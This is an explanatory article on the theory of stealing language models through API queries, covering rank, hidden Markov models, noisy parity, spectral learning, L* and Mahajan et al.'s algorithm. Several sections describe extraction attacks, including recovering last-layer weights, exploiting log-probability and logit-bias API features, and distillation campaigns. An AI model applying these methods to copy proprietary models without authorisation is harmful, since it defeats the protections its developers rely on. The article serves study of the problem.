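# The low-rank theory of stealing language models through API queries

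## What it means to steal a language model, and what low rank is

Model stealing means using query access to a machine-learning model to recover its parameters (the numbers set by training, also called weights) or to build a copy that behaves like it. Language models are an obvious target because they cost a great deal to train, and many of the companies that train them keep the weights secret. These companies still let customers send prompts and read the responses through an API, an interface through which one program calls another. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, ask whether an outsider who can only send queries can recover such a model's parameters or reproduce its behavior.

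Theorists have proved that an outsider can reproduce a model's output distribution with a polynomial number of queries if the model satisfies a condition on its rank. Attacks on real APIs have recovered only the weights of the last layer (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024).

"Polynomial" means that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the vocabulary size and the text length. An exponential number would grow by a constant factor with every extra token and soon exceed any budget. The theory gives a way to reproduce a model's behaviour without recovering its original weights, while the attacks recover only some of the weights and do not reproduce the behaviour.

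### From prompt to probabilities

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The word "stealing" might become two tokens, "steal" and "ing". Theorists call the model's input sequence a history (a prefix or prompt in other papers) and any sequence that may follow it a future.

For a given history, the model computes one real number per vocabulary token, called the token's logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. For example, if the vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, their sum is 11.11, and the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The model draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the history and repeats the process.

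Logits of 7, 6 and 5 would have given the same three probabilities, because softmax cancels any constant added to every logit. Someone who sees only the probabilities therefore cannot tell which logits the model computed. The usual remedy is to pick one set of logits by convention. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, take the logarithm of each probability and subtract their average over the vocabulary, which gives mean-centred logits. In the example, the log-probabilities are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41, and centring them gives 1, 0 and −1, whichever logits produced these probabilities.

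### Weights, weights up to symmetry, and behaviour

The lost constant is a small case of a much larger ambiguity that determines what an attacker can hope to recover. An attacker could seek the exact weights, or the weights up to a change of coordinates, which is some set of weights that computes the same function as the original. An attacker could also seek a copy whose outputs are nearly the same, without recovering the weights.

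No attack that sees only inputs and outputs can guarantee the exact weights, because different weights can compute the same function. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) call exact extraction a strawman for this reason in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*. Many networks contain neurons that multiply their input by a weight, replace a negative result with zero, and then multiply by an output weight. A neuron with input weight 3 and output weight 2 computes 2·max(0, 3x), which is the same function as max(0, 6x), computed by a neuron with input weight 6 and output weight 1. Reordering the neurons in a layer, or adding a dead neuron that never contributes, also leaves the function unchanged. More queries do not help, since networks that compute the same function return the same output for every query.

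Transformers, the architecture behind most current language models, have this freedom on a larger scale. Just before the output, a transformer holds a vector g whose length is the hidden width h, and it computes the logits as Wg, where the matrix W has one row per token. For any invertible h-by-h matrix S,

(W S⁻¹)(S g) = W g.

A second model with last layer W S⁻¹ has identical logits if its earlier layers produce Sg instead of g. Carlini and colleagues prove that the earlier layers can be adjusted to do this. In a transformer without normalization layers, any invertible S works. Real transformers rescale their hidden vectors, so S must preserve length (rotations and reflections), but infinitely many different last layers could still produce the same API outputs.

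A similar thing happens in attention, the component a transformer uses to weigh earlier positions against the current one. Its query matrix Q and key matrix K affect the output only through a product of the two. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, point out that multiplying Q by any invertible matrix and adjusting K to compensate leaves this product unchanged. If Q and K were single numbers, an attacker could not tell 2 and 3 from 6 and 1, because both pairs multiply to 6.

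So weight theft realistically means recovering the weights up to symmetry, which can be surprisingly easy in favourable conditions. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies one attention head that takes a list of d-dimensional vectors and outputs a number. The procedure first queries lists of length one, where the single vector gets all the attention weight, so the output directly reveals the head's value weights. With lists of length two, the attention weight is a sigmoid (an invertible S-shaped function) of a linear expression in the unknown attention matrix. Inverting the sigmoid turns each reply into one linear equation, and about d² replies are enough to solve for the matrix. If the matrix has low rank r, a number of queries proportional to rd suffices. The procedure recovers only the product of Q and K, not the two matrices separately.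 With several heads, even these products are not determined in general. For instance, when two heads attend in the same way, only the sum of their value weights affects the output.

Zheng and colleagues go further by attacking a complete transformer block with several heads, normalization and a feed-forward network. At their largest scale, just over a million parameters, they recover the block up to symmetry using fewer than one query for every two parameters. The copy's relative output error is at most 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ when the target runs in 64-bit arithmetic and about 0.8% in the coarse 16-bit format BF16. This is impressive, but it is not yet an attack on a product. In both studies the attacker feeds in arbitrary real-valued vectors and reads raw numerical outputs, and Zheng and colleagues' target is a single synthetic block. A commercial API takes tokens, and the model behind it passes them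 through many blocks before it produces a reply.

In the low-rank theory, stealing a model means copying its behaviour. Liu and Moitra's algorithm outputs a description of a probability distribution and a procedure for sampling from it, without recovering a transformer or any other network. Such a copy has commercial value, and it is also useful to someone who wants to probe the original for weaknesses, since stolen models often share them.

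In industry the nearest relative is distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, a security report from September 2026, defines the adversarial kind as systematic, unauthorized use of a model's outputs or reasoning to help train, reproduce or improve another model. That is a looser aim than the theorists' one. A distilled model can be useful to its owner while assigning quite different probabilities to individual sentences, whereas the theorists ask for a provable bound on the difference. Jagielski and colleagues draw a similar line between task accuracy, where the copy should get the right answers, and fidelity, where it should also reproduce the original's mistakes. (The word "fidelity" has an unrelated technical meaning in the low-rank literature, and from here on it carries only that one.)

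Even copying only a model's behaviour exactly can take too many queries. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks of width 3k that output zero on all but one in pᵏ inputs, where p is the number of values each input coordinate can take. In the worst case, an attacker needs on the order of pᵏ queries to find an input with a nonzero output. For 8-bit inputs and a network only 30 neurons wide, that is about 10²⁴ queries. A general guarantee of efficient stealing therefore has to restrict the class of models or relax the meaning of "copy", and the low-rank theory does both.

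### What counts as nearly the same

The relaxed standard is total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads with probability 0.9, the probabilities differ by 0.4 for heads and 0.4 for tails, so the distance is 0.4. This distance determines how reliably someone can tell the two coins apart from a single toss. If one of the coins is picked at random and tossed once, someone who sees the result can name the coin correctly at most (1 + 0.4)/2 = 70% of the time.

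Proofs in this area also use Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, or relative entropy, an asymmetric measure of how far one distribution is from another. The KL divergence from P to Q is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P. For the two coins, with natural logarithms, it is 0.51 from P to Q and 0.37 from Q to P. The divergence from P to Q is infinite when Q gives probability zero to an outcome that P can produce. Liu and Moitra state their final guarantee in total variation, but their algorithm depends on a geometric property of KL divergence that total variation lacks.

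The guarantee concerns complete sequences, so it is strict about small errors at each token, which can add up. If a copy's next-token distribution is always within 0.001 of the original's, the standard bound still allows a distance of 1 after a thousand tokens, which would mean the two distributions have nothing in common. The guarantee is more lenient about rare histories. If the original model would produce a certain opening only once in a million samples, what follows that opening can change the total variation distance by at most one millionth. A copy that is close in total variation is therefore not necessarily interchangeable with the original in use, because it could be completely wrong after a secret password or any other prompt that the original would be very unlikely to write.

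### Three kinds of query

How hard it is to reach this standard depends on what each request returns. The theory works with three kinds of request:

- In a **conditional query**, the learner picks any history and receives one random future drawn from the model.
- In an **exact probability query**, the learner picks a history and a future and receives the exact probability of that future given that history.
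- In a **logit query**, the learner picks a history and receives the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens.

*Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024) introduced conditional and exact probability queries to this problem. Some later papers cite it as Mahajan et al. (2023), the citation for an earlier version. Golowich and colleagues use the logit query as their access model.

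Logit queries can simulate the other two kinds of query. The probability of a future of k tokens is the product of k next-token probabilities, so the learner can compute it exactly with k logit queries, appending one more token to the history each time. To sample a random future, the learner draws each token from the returned probabilities. Exact probability queries can also rebuild a full next-token distribution, using two queries per vocabulary token. For a history h, a token o, and a future f that is possible after ho, dividing Pr[of | h] by Pr[f | ho] gives Pr[o | h].

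Conditional queries are much weaker because the learner sees only sampled outcomes and must estimate their probabilities. Estimating a probability of 0.3 to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 8,000 samples.

Nearly every API offers ordinary text generation, which is close to a conditional query but not identical to one. *Create chat completion*, the reference page for OpenAI's chat API, describes a request as a list of messages to which the model writes a reply. The theory needs the learner to be able to pick any history, including one that stops halfway through an answer, which is awkward when an interface always begins a new reply. The page also lists "reasoning tokens" separately from visible output, so for models that reason before they answer, the visible text is only part of the future that the model generated. A temperature other than 1 also rescales the logits, so the learner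 samples from an altered distribution.

Logit queries are less widely available. Golowich and colleagues say that many APIs support them, which seems overstated if it refers to closed commercial models. Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no production model whose API returned the complete logit vector. According to OpenAI's reference page, its API returns log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, while GPT-4's vocabulary has roughly 100,000 tokens. The page also says that users can add a bias between −100 and 100 to the logit of a chosen token. Features like this can help an attacker reach tokens outside the top few. Support varies by model. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, includes an error message stating that log-probabilities are not available for reasoning models, but one user there reports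 that GPT-5.1 still returned some.

To answer exact probability queries, an API would have to score continuations supplied by the user. OpenAI's chat reference lists no such option, only log-probabilities for tokens the model generated. Exact queries are best understood as an intermediate step in the theory, and Kakade and colleagues treat them as a noiseless stand-in for sampling.

### The rank of a matrix and the rank of a model

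Sampling a model at every possible history is infeasible because the number of histories grows exponentially with their length. Some regularity must therefore connect the histories so that measurements at a few of them determine the rest, and in this theory that regularity is low rank.

The rank of a matrix is the largest number of its columns that are linearly independent. The matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) has rank 1, since its second column is twice its first. If the 4 becomes 4.01, the rank jumps to 2, although the matrix has hardly changed. Singular values change only slightly when the matrix does. They are the factors by which a matrix stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and the number of nonzero ones equals the rank. The original matrix has singular values 5 and 0; the altered one has about 5.008 and 0.002. Measured or rounded data rarely gives exact zeros,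 so the rank is estimated by looking for a sharp drop in the singular values. Carlini and colleagues locate this drop by finding the largest ratio between consecutive singular values.

Liu and Moitra define the rank of a language model using one matrix for each position t in a sequence of total length T. The matrix has a column for every history of length t and a row for every future of length T − t, and each cell contains the probability Pr[future | history]. The model has rank at most S if every one of these matrices has rank at most S. Kakade and colleagues also include shorter futures, which does not change the rank because the probability of a short future is the sum of the probabilities of its full-length extensions.

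Each column of the matrix holds all the model's predictions after one history. If the rank is S, then at each position the column of every history is a linear combination of the columns of the same S or fewer basis histories. So S numbers are enough to summarise any history, however long, for the purpose of predicting what follows.

Low rank alone does not make a model easy to store or learn. With a vocabulary of two symbols and T = 20, the matrix at the midpoint has 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns. With 100,000 tokens, even histories of length two give ten billion columns. The S basis columns are few, but each is exponentially long. In *Vignettes in Learning Theory I*, a talk on this work, Moitra stresses that it is not obvious at first that a low-rank model has a short description. He says the solution is to exploit relations between the matrices at neighbouring positions.

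### Hidden Markov models

The standard example of a low-rank model is the hidden Markov model, or HMM. Here an unseen state changes at random and emits one symbol per step. Three sets of numbers specify it: the probability of starting in each state, the probability that each state emits each symbol, and the probability of moving from each state to each other state. The probability of a sequence x₁, x₂, …, x_T is a sum over all hidden paths s₁, s₂, …, s_T, in which each path contributes

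start(s₁) · emit(x₁ | s₁) · move(s₂ | s₁) · emit(x₂ | s₂) · … · emit(x_T | s_T).

Liu and Moitra call HMMs "in some sense the original language model", with a history going back to Claude Shannon's work in 1951. They study HMMs as a simplified case because nobody can yet prove much about a full transformer.

An HMM with S states has rank at most S, and the proof is short. Fix t, a history h of length t and a future f. Let s be the hidden state that is about to emit the next symbol. By the law of total probability,

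Pr[f | h] = Σₛ Pr[f | s, h] · Pr[s | h].

Once the state s is known, the history carries no further information about what comes next (this is the Markov property), so Pr[f | s, h] = Pr[f | s], and

Pr[f | h] = Σₛ Pr[f | s] · Pr[s | h].

The right-hand side is a matrix product. The left factor has one row per future and S columns, and the right factor has S rows and one column per history, so the product has rank at most S. After a history of probability zero, the state has no well-defined distribution. Kakade and colleagues assign all states equal probability in that case, and the same proof holds.

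For example, suppose there are two states, and at each step the state stays the same with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. State 1 emits the symbol a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. State 2 does the reverse. Both states are equally likely at the start.

Take futures of length two. From state 1, the probability of a is 0.8. The next symbol is then a with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so the future aa has probability 0.8 × 0.74 = 0.592. The other three follow in the same way. For aa, ab, ba and bb, in that order, the probabilities are

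- from state 1: (0.592, 0.208, 0.148, 0.052)
- from state 2: (0.052, 0.148, 0.208, 0.592)

What a history contributes is a belief about the current state. Consider the history aa. The start gives weight 0.5 to each state, and emitting a turns this into 0.4 and 0.1. A step of movement makes it 0.37 and 0.13; a second a makes it 0.296 and 0.026; another step of movement makes it 0.269 and 0.053. Dividing by the total, 0.322, gives probability 0.835 for state 1 and 0.165 for state 2. The same computation puts state 1 at 0.433 after ab, 0.567 after ba and 0.165 after bb. Mixing the two vectors in these proportions fills in the matrix:

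| Future | after aa | after ab | after ba | after bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 0.503 | 0.286 | 0.358 | 0.141 |
| ab | 0.198 | 0.174 | 0.182 | 0.158 |
| ba | 0.158 | 0.182 | 0.174 | 0.198 |
| bb | 0.141 | 0.358 | 0.286 | 0.503 |

Every column of this matrix is a mixture of the same two vectors, and no two columns are proportional, so the rank is exactly 2. The singular values are 1.041, 0.372, 0 and 0. The rank stays at 2 for longer sequences, even when histories and futures of ten symbols give a matrix with over a million entries.

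A learner can exploit this without knowing about the hidden states. Suppose the learner uses aa and bb as basis histories. The column for ba is 0.60 times the column for aa plus 0.40 times the column for bb, so measurements after aa and bb, together with these two coefficients, give every prediction after ba. The choice of basis matters. If the basis is aa and ab instead, the column for bb is −0.665 times the column for aa plus 1.665 times the column for ab. This is equally correct in exact arithmetic, but an error of 0.01 in the ab column becomes an error of nearly 0.017 in the bb column. Over many steps such amplification can ruin a copy, and much of the later algorithms is designed to control it.

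The number of states is only an upper limit on the rank. If both states in the example emitted a with probability 0.5, the hidden state would not affect the output and the rank would drop to 1. Kakade and colleagues remark that the gap between the rank and the number of states can be exponential. A theorem about all low-rank models is therefore much stronger than a theorem about HMMs with few states.

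However, it does not apply to modern language models. Moitra explains in his talk that their probability matrices contain a large identity matrix, which has full rank. This can happen if a model reliably repeats a string on request. If the histories are requests to repeat each of a thousand different strings of equal length, and the futures are the strings themselves, the matrix has entries close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere. Its rank is therefore a thousand, and a longer list of strings raises it further. The low-rank theory became relevant to deployed models only when Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found that the corresponding matrix of mean-centred logits is approximately low rank in real models.

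## 1987 to 2022: why asking questions beats watching samples

A low-rank model has a few basis histories whose predictions determine the predictions for all other histories, but a learner still has to find out what those few predictions are. A learner who only collects random text from the model can fail at this even when the rank is 2. The standard example is a problem called learning parity with noise, and it is the reason the later theory lets the learner query the model.

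### A secret in the last bit

The parity of a set of bits is 0 if the number of ones is even and 1 if it is odd. A model could write 101 bits, of which the first 100 are fair coin flips. The last is the parity of the bits at certain secret positions, except that the model flips it with probability α. If the secret positions are 2, 3 and 5 and a text begins 01101, the three secret bits are all 1, so their parity is 1. With α = 0.25, the last bit would then be 1 three times out of four. The learner sees complete texts and has to work out the secret positions.

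Without noise, this is easy. Each text gives one linear equation modulo 2 in 100 unknowns, where unknown i is 1 if position i is secret. Slightly more than 100 texts almost always determine the solution, and Gaussian elimination finds it. But elimination adds equations together, and with noise each addition compounds the errors. A sum of k noisy equations is correct with probability (1 + (1 − 2α)ᵏ)/2. At α = 0.25 and k = 50, this probability exceeds one half by less than 10⁻¹⁵.

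The difficulty is the number of candidate sets, not a lack of data. The correct set of positions predicts the last bit 75% of the time and every other set predicts it exactly half the time, so a learner could score each candidate on the same collection of texts and keep the best. By a standard bound, about 2,400 texts are enough for the correct set to score highest with 99% probability. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, roughly 10³⁰, and the learner can't improve a guess step by step, because a set with 49 of the 50 secret positions right predicts no better than chance.

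Some methods are faster than exhaustive search, but nobody knows one that runs in polynomial time. In *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models*, Mossel and Roch (2006) state the conjecture that, for some noise rate below one half, no efficient algorithm learns parities from random examples. They trace it to Michael Kearns's work on learners that use only averages over their data. Such learners do badly here because an average that would reveal one secret set gives no information about the others.

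This is an unproven assumption. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, describe it as a foundation for cryptography, from symmetric-key schemes to public-key encryption. They call it a central open question whether random instances are hard if the worst ones are. Some evidence suggests that easy instances are uncommon. Aggarwal, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Hardness Amplification for (Sparse) LPN*, prove that anyone with an algorithm that solves a small fraction of instances could turn it into one that solves almost all instances of a shorter, less noisy version of the problem.

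Beliefs about hardness can change. *Quantum approaches to learning parity with noise* (2026) points out that learning parity with noise is similar to learning with errors, which uses a larger modulus and underlies lattice cryptography. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum attack on some structured versions of learning with errors. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), Anthropic reported no better attack by ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems.

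### Noisy parity as a hidden Markov model

Mossel and Roch connected this puzzle to hidden Markov models. The hidden state only has to hold the bit about to appear in the text and the parity of the bits at the secret positions so far, which makes four states. At a secret position, the model adds the current bit to the running parity; elsewhere, it leaves the parity unchanged. It then flips a fair coin for the next bit. At the end, it emits the parity, with noise.

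An efficient algorithm for learning every HMM from samples would therefore also solve noisy parity. The difficulty lies in the construction's transition matrices, which all have rank 2 and determinant 0. The next state depends on the current one only through the updated parity, so the four states have only two distributions over successors.

Four states are enough only if the transition rules can change from one position to the next. Kakade and colleagues use one fixed set of rules, so the state must also record the position, and they need 4T states for a text of length T. The rank, as the low-rank theory defines it, is still at most 2 at every position, because two histories of equal length with the same running parity give the same probabilities for everything that follows. If the conjecture is right, then low rank alone does not make a model learnable from samples.

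Other models besides HMMs are also hard to learn from samples. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (2026) builds noisy parity into a model that generates bits one at a time, applying the same logistic rule at every step. Under the same kind of assumption, no efficient learner can predict that model's final output from examples of prompts and final outputs.

### What three consecutive symbols can reveal

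Many HMMs can still be learned from samples. Mossel and Roch give a polynomial-time algorithm that works when no matrix has a determinant too close to zero. They also show that this condition is nearly the best possible. Mixing a tiny amount of the identity matrix into each matrix of the parity construction makes the determinants nonzero, but a learner would need very many samples to notice any difference.

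Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, found a simpler method that uses only the first three symbols of each sampled text. It starts from a way of writing an HMM's probabilities as a product of matrices. For each symbol x, let A(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is

emit(x | j) · move(i | j),

the probability that state j emits x and the model then moves to state i. To get the probability of a sequence, take the vector of starting probabilities, multiply it by A(x₁), then by A(x₂) and so on, and add up the entries of the result.

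A learner cannot observe the matrices A(x), since they refer to hidden states. However, it would be just as good to know

B(x) = G · A(x) · G⁻¹

for some invertible matrix G, because every G⁻¹ in a product meets a G and cancels. This is the same freedom that prevents an attacker from pinning down a transformer's last layer, except that here it helps the learner, who can choose a G that makes B(x) computable from visible symbols.

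The algorithm has three steps:

1. Sample many texts and estimate three kinds of table: P₁, the probability of each first symbol; P₂₁, the probability of each pair of first and second symbols; and, for every symbol x, P₃ₓ₁, the probability of each combination of first and third symbols with x in between.
2. Compute the singular values of P₂₁ and the directions that belong to them. For an HMM with m states, keep the output directions of the m largest values as the columns of a matrix U.
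3. Set B(x) = (UᵀP₃ₓ₁)(UᵀP₂₁)⁺, where ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, a version of the matrix inverse that also works for matrices that are not square. The starting vector becomes UᵀP₁, and another vector computed from P₁, P₂₁ and U replaces the final adding-up.

The two-state HMM from the earlier example shows the method at work. Its states persist with probability 0.9 and emit their preferred symbol with probability 0.8. There are as many symbols as states, so no compression is necessary and U can be the identity. With exact frequencies, the pairs aa and bb each have probability 0.322, and ab and ba each have 0.178. Among triples with a in the middle, aaa has probability 0.2258, aab and baa have 0.0962 each, and bab has 0.0818. Multiplying the triple table by the inverse of the pair table gives

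B(a) = [ 0.772  −0.128 ; 0.228  0.128 ],

with the semicolon separating the two rows. The starting vector is (0.5, 0.5). Applying B(a) to it four times and adding up the entries gives 0.162, the correct probability of aaaa, although the learner has only looked at triples. The same matrices work for sequences of any length. The entry −0.128 makes it plain that B(a) is not a table of probabilities: the learner has copied the model's behaviour without finding its emission or transition matrix.

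This works only if every state has a positive starting probability and the emission and transition matrices both have rank m. The condition on emissions rules out a state whose output distribution is a mixture of other states' distributions, since the learner could confuse it with that mixture.

The number of samples needed also depends on how close the matrices are to losing rank. The leading term in Hsu and colleagues' bound is inversely proportional to σ(O)² · σ(P₂₁)⁴, where O is the emission matrix and σ denotes the m-th largest singular value. In the example, these singular values are 0.6 and 0.144. If the states preferred their symbols with probability 0.51 instead of 0.8, the singular values would fall to 0.02 and 0.00016, and the leading term would grow by a factor of about 6 × 10¹⁴. A polynomial algorithm can therefore be impractical when the states have nearly identical emission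 probabilities.

Noisy parity fails both rank conditions. It has four hidden states at each position but only two symbols, so the emission matrix has rank at most 2, and the transition matrix also has rank 2. Every pair of opening bits has probability 1/4 and every triple has probability 1/8, whatever the secret is, so the algorithm receives exactly the same tables for different secrets.

Hsu and colleagues note that a learner can relax the condition on emissions by looking at several symbols at once. This helps if two states emit the same symbols but lead to different successors. For noisy parity, though, the learner gets no signal until it considers every secret position together with the last bit. If the secret positions are spread over the whole text, a table of all the combinations has about 10³⁰ entries.

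Recovering an HMM's parameters, rather than just its output distribution, raises a separate difficulty because different parameters can produce the same distribution. Mossel and Roch mention the mildest case, in which the names of the hidden states are arbitrary, so no data can reveal them. In *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, Zubia and Jansen (2026) ask how hard it is to decide whether a given HMM is identifiable, meaning that no other HMM in a specified family has the same output distribution. They prove that an algorithm can always decide this using polynomial memory, though it may take exponential time. For some simply described families, the problem is coNP-hard even with only two output symbols, so no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP.

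This result still holds when queries are allowed, because the input to the problem is already the complete HMM, and the task is only to decide whether another HMM would match it. But the result does not prevent copying behaviour.

### Asking about one position at a time

Conditional queries make noisy parity almost trivial to learn. To test position i, the learner submits a history of 100 bits with a 1 in position i and zeros everywhere else, and asks the model to continue. If i is a secret position, the parity is 1 and the model outputs 1 with probability 1 − α; otherwise it outputs 1 with probability α. The learner repeats the query and takes a majority vote.

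Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average of independent samples can stray from its expected value, gives the number of repetitions. With m queries, the majority is wrong with probability at most

exp(−2m(½ − α)²).

For α = 0.25 this is exp(−m/8). If each of the 100 votes, one per position, fails with probability at most 0.0001, the probability of any mistake is at most 0.01. That requires m ≥ 8 · ln(10,000) ≈ 73.7, or 74 queries per position and 7,400 in all. More noise increases the number of queries needed but does not stop the attack. At α = 0.49, the same calculation gives about 46,000 queries per position. With exact probability queries, one query per position is enough, because the answer shows whether the probability is α or 1 − α.

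For a learner that only sees random texts, each text has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of matching any particular one of these 100 histories. Queries help because they let the learner directly test histories that the model would almost never write. The secret set found this way then predicts the last bit for all ordinary histories.

Kakade and colleagues remark that this solution is tailored to noisy parity. The learner knew which histories to ask about because it was told in advance that the model was computing a parity. To copy an unfamiliar model, it must discover useful histories as it goes.

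### Angluin's table of histories and tests

A method for this already existed for a simpler kind of machine, the deterministic finite automaton, which reads a string one symbol at a time. It is always in one of finitely many states, and the current state and next symbol determine, without randomness, which state it moves to. Its only output is yes if it finishes in an accepting state and no otherwise.

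*Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced L*, an algorithm that learns any deterministic finite automaton exactly. The learner can ask a teacher two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner submits a string and the teacher answers whether the automaton accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a guess at the whole automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a string on which the guess is wrong.

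The method works because the learner can recognise a state by its future. Two histories are equivalent if the automaton gives the same answer for both, whatever string follows them. In the smallest automaton for the task, each class of equivalent histories corresponds to exactly one state. Algorithms of this type typically rely on this correspondence, according to Fisman's *Inferring Regular Languages and ω-Languages*. L* therefore keeps a table with a row for each history and a column for each test, which is a string to append. Each entry is the answer to the membership query for the history followed by the test. The table is a small yes-or-no analogue of the matrix of histories and futures that defines the rank of a language model.

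The learner starts with the empty history and the empty test. *Learning Automata* (2024), a set of course notes adapted from Angluin's paper, gives two checks that it then repeats:

- The table is **closed** if extending any chosen history by one symbol gives a row that some chosen history already has. If an extension has a new row, the learner adds it to the chosen histories.
- The table is **consistent** if two chosen histories with equal rows still have equal rows after any one further symbol. If some symbol x followed by a test e separates them, the learner adds xe as a new test.

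Once the table passes both checks, it describes an automaton. Each distinct row is a state, the row of the empty history is the starting state, and appending a symbol to a history gives the row of the next state. The learner submits this automaton as its guess. If it receives a counterexample, it adds the counterexample and all its prefixes to the chosen histories and repeats the process.

For example, a learner can use five membership queries and one equivalence query to identify the two-state automaton that accepts strings of 0s and 1s with an odd number of 1s. It first asks whether the automaton accepts the empty string (no), 0 (no) and 1 (yes). The row for 1 is new, so the table is not closed, and the learner adds 1 to the chosen histories. It then asks about 10 (yes) and 11 (no). Both rows match earlier ones, so the table is now closed. The resulting automaton has a "no" state and a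 "yes" state. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 switches it. The equivalence query confirms that this automaton is correct.

No two-state automaton ever forces L* to use a counterexample, but three states can. Suppose that the automaton accepts strings in which the number of 1s is a multiple of three. The same five queries now return yes, yes, no, no and no. The table is closed with two rows, and the learner wrongly guesses that once a 1 has appeared the answer stays no forever. The teacher might return 111 as a counterexample. After the learner adds 11 and 111, the histories 1 and 11 have the same row, but a further 1 separates them: 11 is a no and 111 is a yes. The learner adds 1 as a test and obtains

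| History | Nothing appended | 1 appended |
|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | no |
| 1 | no | no |
| 11 | no | yes |
| 111 | yes | no |

There are now three distinct rows, and the next guess is correct. The whole run takes 14 membership queries and two equivalence queries.

The table stops growing because two histories that lead to the same state of the true automaton always have equal rows. If the smallest correct automaton has n states, the table has at most n distinct rows. Fixing a failure of closure adds a distinct row, fixing a failure of consistency splits a group of equal rows, and every counterexample leads to one of these failures before the next guess. The learner therefore makes at most n − 1 wrong guesses and uses at most n tests. If no counterexample is longer than ℓ symbols, it chooses at most n + ℓ(n − 1) histories. For an alphabet of k symbols, it makes fewer than n(k + 1)(n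 + ℓ(n − 1)) membership queries, which is polynomial in n, k and ℓ.

### Learning automata without questions

Passive learning is much harder, at least in the worst case. As Zubia and Jansen recount, Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a given set of labelled strings is NP-complete. His proof doesn't settle how hard the problem is for a typical automaton.

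*Polynomial-Time Learning of Random Automata from One Label per Word* (Cheng, 2026) gives a polynomial-time learner that makes no queries. For almost all automata with randomly chosen transitions, it learns to predict acceptance from random strings, each with a yes-or-no label. Most of the work is in telling states apart. The learner has to compare how the same hidden state responds to two different continuations, but each sampled string has only one. Cheng estimates the comparison indirectly, from statistics on histories of two consecutive lengths. L*, which can make queries, submits the same history twice with different continuations.

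In the baseline version of Cheng's algorithm, the first batch of samples alone grows like n to the power 573,722 for strings as long as the number of states n. The result is important for theory because it shows that a random automaton is not hard to learn in the way that noisy parity seems to be, but nobody could run the algorithm with those settings. The result also does not cover models designed to be hard to learn.

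L* does not apply directly to a language model. No API answers equivalence queries, although random testing is a reasonable substitute. If a guess is wrong on more than 1% of strings, testing 459 random strings will reveal an error with 99% probability. The more serious problem is that a language model gives probabilities, while an automaton gives a yes or a no. Even very similar histories may therefore have slightly different rows, so counting distinct rows no longer keeps the table small. Kakade and colleagues solved this problem in 2023 by counting linearly independent rows instead.

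## 2023: Mahajan et al. copy any low-rank model from exact probabilities

Kakade and colleagues extended the L* algorithm from yes-or-no answers to probabilities. Their algorithm copies any low-rank model over two symbols if the learner can ask for exact conditional probabilities.

Later papers cite the work under two names because its two versions order the authors differently. The February 2023 preprint lists Sham Kakade first, and the version published at the Conference on Learning Theory that July lists Gaurav Mahajan first.

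Kakade and colleagues were thinking of interactive training, in which a developer asks human annotators to complete prompts that a language model wrote. The annotators stand in for the unknown distribution, and each completion is a conditional sample. Kakade and colleagues also wanted to know whether the easy solution to noisy parity extends to every HMM, and whether L* has a statistical counterpart. Their stated motives did not include theft, and Liu and Moitra, who recast the problem as model stealing in 2024, acknowledge the difference. The mathematics carries over unchanged because an API can take the annotators' place.

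### Basis histories and operators

Fix a text length T. For each length t, let Fₜ be the set of possible futures and let Bₜ be a set of basis histories whose predictions span the predictions of all histories of that length. Write Pr[Fₜ | Bₜ] for the matrix with one row per future and one column per basis history. Every history h of length t then has a list of coefficients β(h) such that

Pr[Fₜ | h] = Pr[Fₜ | Bₜ] · β(h).

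The learner needs at most r basis histories at each length. But there are exponentially many histories, so it cannot store β(h) for each one and must compute it as the text grows. It can do this because the matrices for neighbouring lengths overlap. For a basis history b, token o and future f, the matrix for length t contains Pr[of | b] and the matrix for length t + 1 contains Pr[f | bo]. The first is the second multiplied by Pr[o | b].

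The learner therefore stores a small matrix A(o, t), called an operator, for each token o and each length t. It satisfies

Pr[Fₜ₊₁ | Bₜ₊₁] · A(o, t) = Pr[oFₜ₊₁ | Bₜ],

where oFₜ₊₁ stands for the futures that begin with o. This equation always has a solution. On the right, the column for b equals Pr[o | b] times the column of predictions after bo. Since bo is a history of length t + 1, its column is a combination of the columns for Bₜ₊₁, with coefficients β(bo). Taking Pr[o | b] · β(bo) as the column of A(o, t) for each b solves the equation.

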